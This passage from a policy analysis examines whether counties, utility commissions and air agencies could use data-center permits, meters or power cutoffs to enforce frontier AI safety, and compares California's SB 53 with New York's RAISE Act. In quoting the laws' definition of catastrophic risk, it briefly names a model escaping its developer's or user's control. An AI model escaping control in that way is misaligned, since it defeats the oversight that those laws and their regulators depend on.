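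Billing meters commonly record electricity use every 15 minutes, but this method of detecting training would need 1,800 readings in that time. An application for a new campus contains no readings, because the campus hasn't been built. Even a meter that detected training would not show whose model was being trained or whether anyone had tested it for dangerous abilities.

### One condition at three public bodies

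Suppose a public body approves a gigawatt campus on one condition. Before any training run there of more than 10²⁶ operations, an independent evaluator must review the AI company's safety plan, test its latest existing model (the new one has not been trained yet) and report the results. A county, a utility commission and an air agency would each run into different problems.

| | County | Utility commission | Air agency |
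|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Effects of the land use | Rates, reliability and utility spending | Emissions |
| Information | Site plans, often without a tenant | Load, contracts and meter data | Generators, fuel and running hours |
| Skill | Planning | Power engineering, economics and law | Combustion and air modeling |
| Enforcement | Revoking the permit or suing | Contract penalties or disconnection | Fines for breaking air rules |

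A county could try to write the condition into a special use permit, but permit conditions normally have to address effects of the land use, such as noise or traffic. A dangerous model could harm people far from its training site, so the county would struggle to describe the danger as an effect of the land use. A developer could accept the condition voluntarily in a development agreement, but the developer is often not the company that will train the model. A developer with no tenant yet, like the one at Fort Meade, could only promise to put the condition in a future lease.

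California has largely blocked local governments from using control of sites and power as a safety lever. Its AI safety law, SB 53, overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier AI developers manage catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). A court might treat a term that a developer accepted voluntarily differently from an ordinance, but a county that relied on this would be taking a legal risk.

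The county would also have to judge the evaluator's work. It can check a noise study against a limit of 65 decibels, but no equivalent limit exists for how dangerous a model may be. The county's main sanction would be to revoke the permit for a campus that, at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, could be worth more than everything else in the county. It would probably learn of a violation only if the company or a whistleblower reported it.

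A utility commission, which the NYU researchers called an indirect regulator of AI, has better information, but the conditions it sets concern the power system. In July 2026, Texas approved an AI data center next to a wind farm on condition that it cut its power use quickly in grid emergencies (Wilden, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, 2026). A commission that tried to require a safety evaluation would invite an appeal, and the data center would have a strong case where the utility has a duty to serve.

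The commission could take the more modest step of requiring fast meters at very large sites. The swings in load that reveal training are also a technical problem for grid operators, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, so the requirement would be part of the commission's existing job of protecting the grid. The meter data would be some of the best evidence available to any public body that a site was training a model. The commission could not act on that evidence itself, but with the legislature's permission it could pass the data to an agency that could.

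Texas has shown that a state can use grid access to obtain information about more than electricity. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect. Projects that did not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid, according to Patel's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). A state could also ask about AI training, though a developer without a tenant could not answer. One drawback is that the accompanying pause on new connections could affect the grid operator's next long-term load forecast, according to officials cited in Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

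An air agency has the weakest legal basis for a permit condition tied to a safety evaluation. It can limit a generator's hours because running it produces pollution, but a safety evaluation does not change the generator's emissions. Fuel records from a campus with its own turbines would show roughly how much energy it used, and so the most computing it could have done, but not what the computing was for.

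Air law has larger fines than most planning codes, but enforcement can be slow, as in the Southaven lawsuit. An AI company that ignored the condition could finish the six-day run in the example long before any agency scheduled a hearing.

### Cutting the power

A public body that can disconnect a data center can act without first winning a lawsuit. A Texas law, published in Counsel Stack's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2026), already requires utilities to have a plan for cutting power to very large customers and to install any necessary equipment before connecting them. The plan applies during "firm load shed," when the grid operator orders blackouts because supply can't meet demand.

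The rule covers customers of 75 megawatts or more, according to Utility Dive. It applies to those connected after December 31, 2025, except critical services, and the utility must consult the customer about the cut if it can, according to the law firm Butler Snow. Before blackouts begin, once the grid operator has used nearly all its market tools, it can also have utilities order large customers to reduce their load or switch to backup generators, according to the Texas Legislature. The law's supporters had in mind Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when millions of households lost power while nearby industrial plants kept running.

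An AI emergency is not a legal reason to use this equipment, so the legislature would have to make it one. It would also have to name someone able to recognize such an emergency, because grid operators watch voltage and frequency, not AI models. Notice could be another problem, since a day's warning could defeat the purpose of cutting power in an AI emergency. Texas has a separate voluntary program that pays large customers to reduce their load, and it must give them at least 24 hours' warning. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG said such programs should not cut off customers without notice. Some data centers hold billions of dollars' worth of sensitive equipment.

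Cutting a site's grid power might not stop the servers either, because backup generators could take over. A 100-megawatt site running on diesel would burn about 7,100 gallons an hour, or about a million gallons over the six-day training run in the example. Few sites are likely to store that much, so a grid cutoff would probably interrupt a long run. It would have much less effect on a campus with its own gas turbines and a pipeline. It also would not delete a trained model or stop copies of it from running at other sites.

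The Texas law still has some value as a precedent. Campuses that connect from 2026 onward will already have the switches, so if legislators later decide they need an AI shutdown power, they can write the legal authority without first requiring retrofits at the largest new sites.

### Moving elsewhere

Developers can build elsewhere when a county refuses them, and this is a much more serious objection to local safety rules than to local noise rules. A county that turns away a noisy campus solves its own problem even if the developer builds it two counties over. But if a county refuses a campus because it fears advanced AI, and the company trains the same model somewhere else, its residents face the same danger and the county loses the tax revenue.

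Local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of data center projects in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that is roughly five gigawatts. Some of those projects have probably moved or are only late. Evidence is lacking that any of the delays made an AI model safer. Developers could also spread training over many smaller sites, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which would weaken rules that cover only large ones.

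A national moratorium would prevent companies from moving projects between states. To keep them from moving abroad, the Sanders bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The ban would be strong while American companies lead in chip design, but it would not stop countries from using chips they make themselves, such as Huawei's in China. The bill cites the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said they would support slowing down if other countries did too, but a pause in American construction would not by itself meet that condition.

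### Preemption

Higher levels of government can also take this control away. West Virginia's legislature cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks when it barred counties from limiting data centers. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws, but a December 2025 executive order exempts data center laws from that plan. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, considers the exemption narrow. The same order directs federal agencies to look for funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws," and that provision does not exempt data center laws.

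An ordinary noise limit or electricity tariff probably falls within the exemption. A permit condition about testing AI models looks much more like an AI law, so a state that used its permits for AI safety could lose the protection its data center rules now have. Congress has not passed the override, and a court would have to decide which rules are exempt. But a county attorney who reads the order will probably advise the commissioners to limit their conditions to noise and water.

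### Time gained and approvals that last

Supporters of a pause argue that it would give governments time to write AI rules. The Sanders bill fits this argument better than most local moratoria because it names the laws that Congress must pass first. The freeze would lift only after all of them passed, so if Congress created a federal review of AI models but could not agree on how to share the industry's wealth, construction would remain frozen even though the main safety demand had been met. But technology companies would have a strong reason to support an AI law if they couldn't build until it passed.

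A pause on construction would not pause AI development, because companies could keep training models at every data center already running. Nvidia says its Rubin system can train a model with a quarter as many chips as the previous generation. The bill would probably block companies from installing the new racks at existing sites, since it bans upgrades and its definition of a data center includes server racks. But it would not stop them from finding better ways to train models on the chips they have.

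An approval can also stay in force after the knowledge behind it is out of date. Meta's second power contract in Louisiana would last 20 years, while the threshold of 10²⁶ operations already looks low after three years. A county that leaves AI terms out of its agreement may find it hard to add them later, especially if it has frozen its rules for the project, as Frederick County did. But detailed safety terms written now will probably be out of date before the campus opens.

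An agreement could avoid both problems by requiring everyone who uses the site to follow whatever AI safety laws are in force at the time. The county would not have to predict the future or choose a threshold. The term would add little where AI companies must obey those laws anyway, but it would give the county or utility a contractual remedy if they broke them. The term works only if such laws exist and somebody enforces them.

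### Laws that put a named body in charge

California and New York have passed laws that regulate AI safety directly. Both require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The two laws define that risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The definition covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

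| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives safety reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Risk from models a company uses internally | Summaries go to the state in confidence | Same, normally every three months |
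| Local safety rules for AI developers | Overridden | Nothing comparable in the disclosure and reporting rules |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state. A company that trains its model in Texas still has to comply if it offers the model in New York. This removes most of the incentive to move, because avoiding the law would mean giving up customers in New York as well as a building site.

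The law also deals with several parts of the capacity gap. AI companies must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in immediate danger, so the office does not have to detect it from power records. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue share the office's costs. The office can write its own rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Only a handful of companies are large enough to be covered, so one small expert staff could get to know all of them. If safety rules worked through sites instead, every county with a campus would need similar experts.

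It is too early to judge whether the office will have enough people with the right skills. It is part of a department that regulates banks and insurers, and it does not have to publish its first annual report until 2028. Outsiders will have trouble checking its work because the incident reports and internal risk assessments are exempt from the state's public records law. Outside groups had the same problem with redacted power contracts in Georgia and Michigan.

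The state's powers over the developers are also limited. The law does not require an outside evaluation before a training run, as the hypothetical condition would. Companies must explain how they use third parties to assess risks and, when they release a model, say how far outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, a single Clean Air Act violation that lasts a year can cost a company up to $45 million.

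Counties and utilities could support such an office without judging any AI themselves. A large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop or run a frontier model in New York. A power contract could require the data center's owner to confirm each year that every tenant covered by the law has filed one. A clerk could check the confirmation against the office's records. The utility commission could also send the office data from fast power meters, which might show training at a site whose owner had reported none. The legislature would probably have to authorize both steps, since a utility commission's standards give it no reason to request this information.
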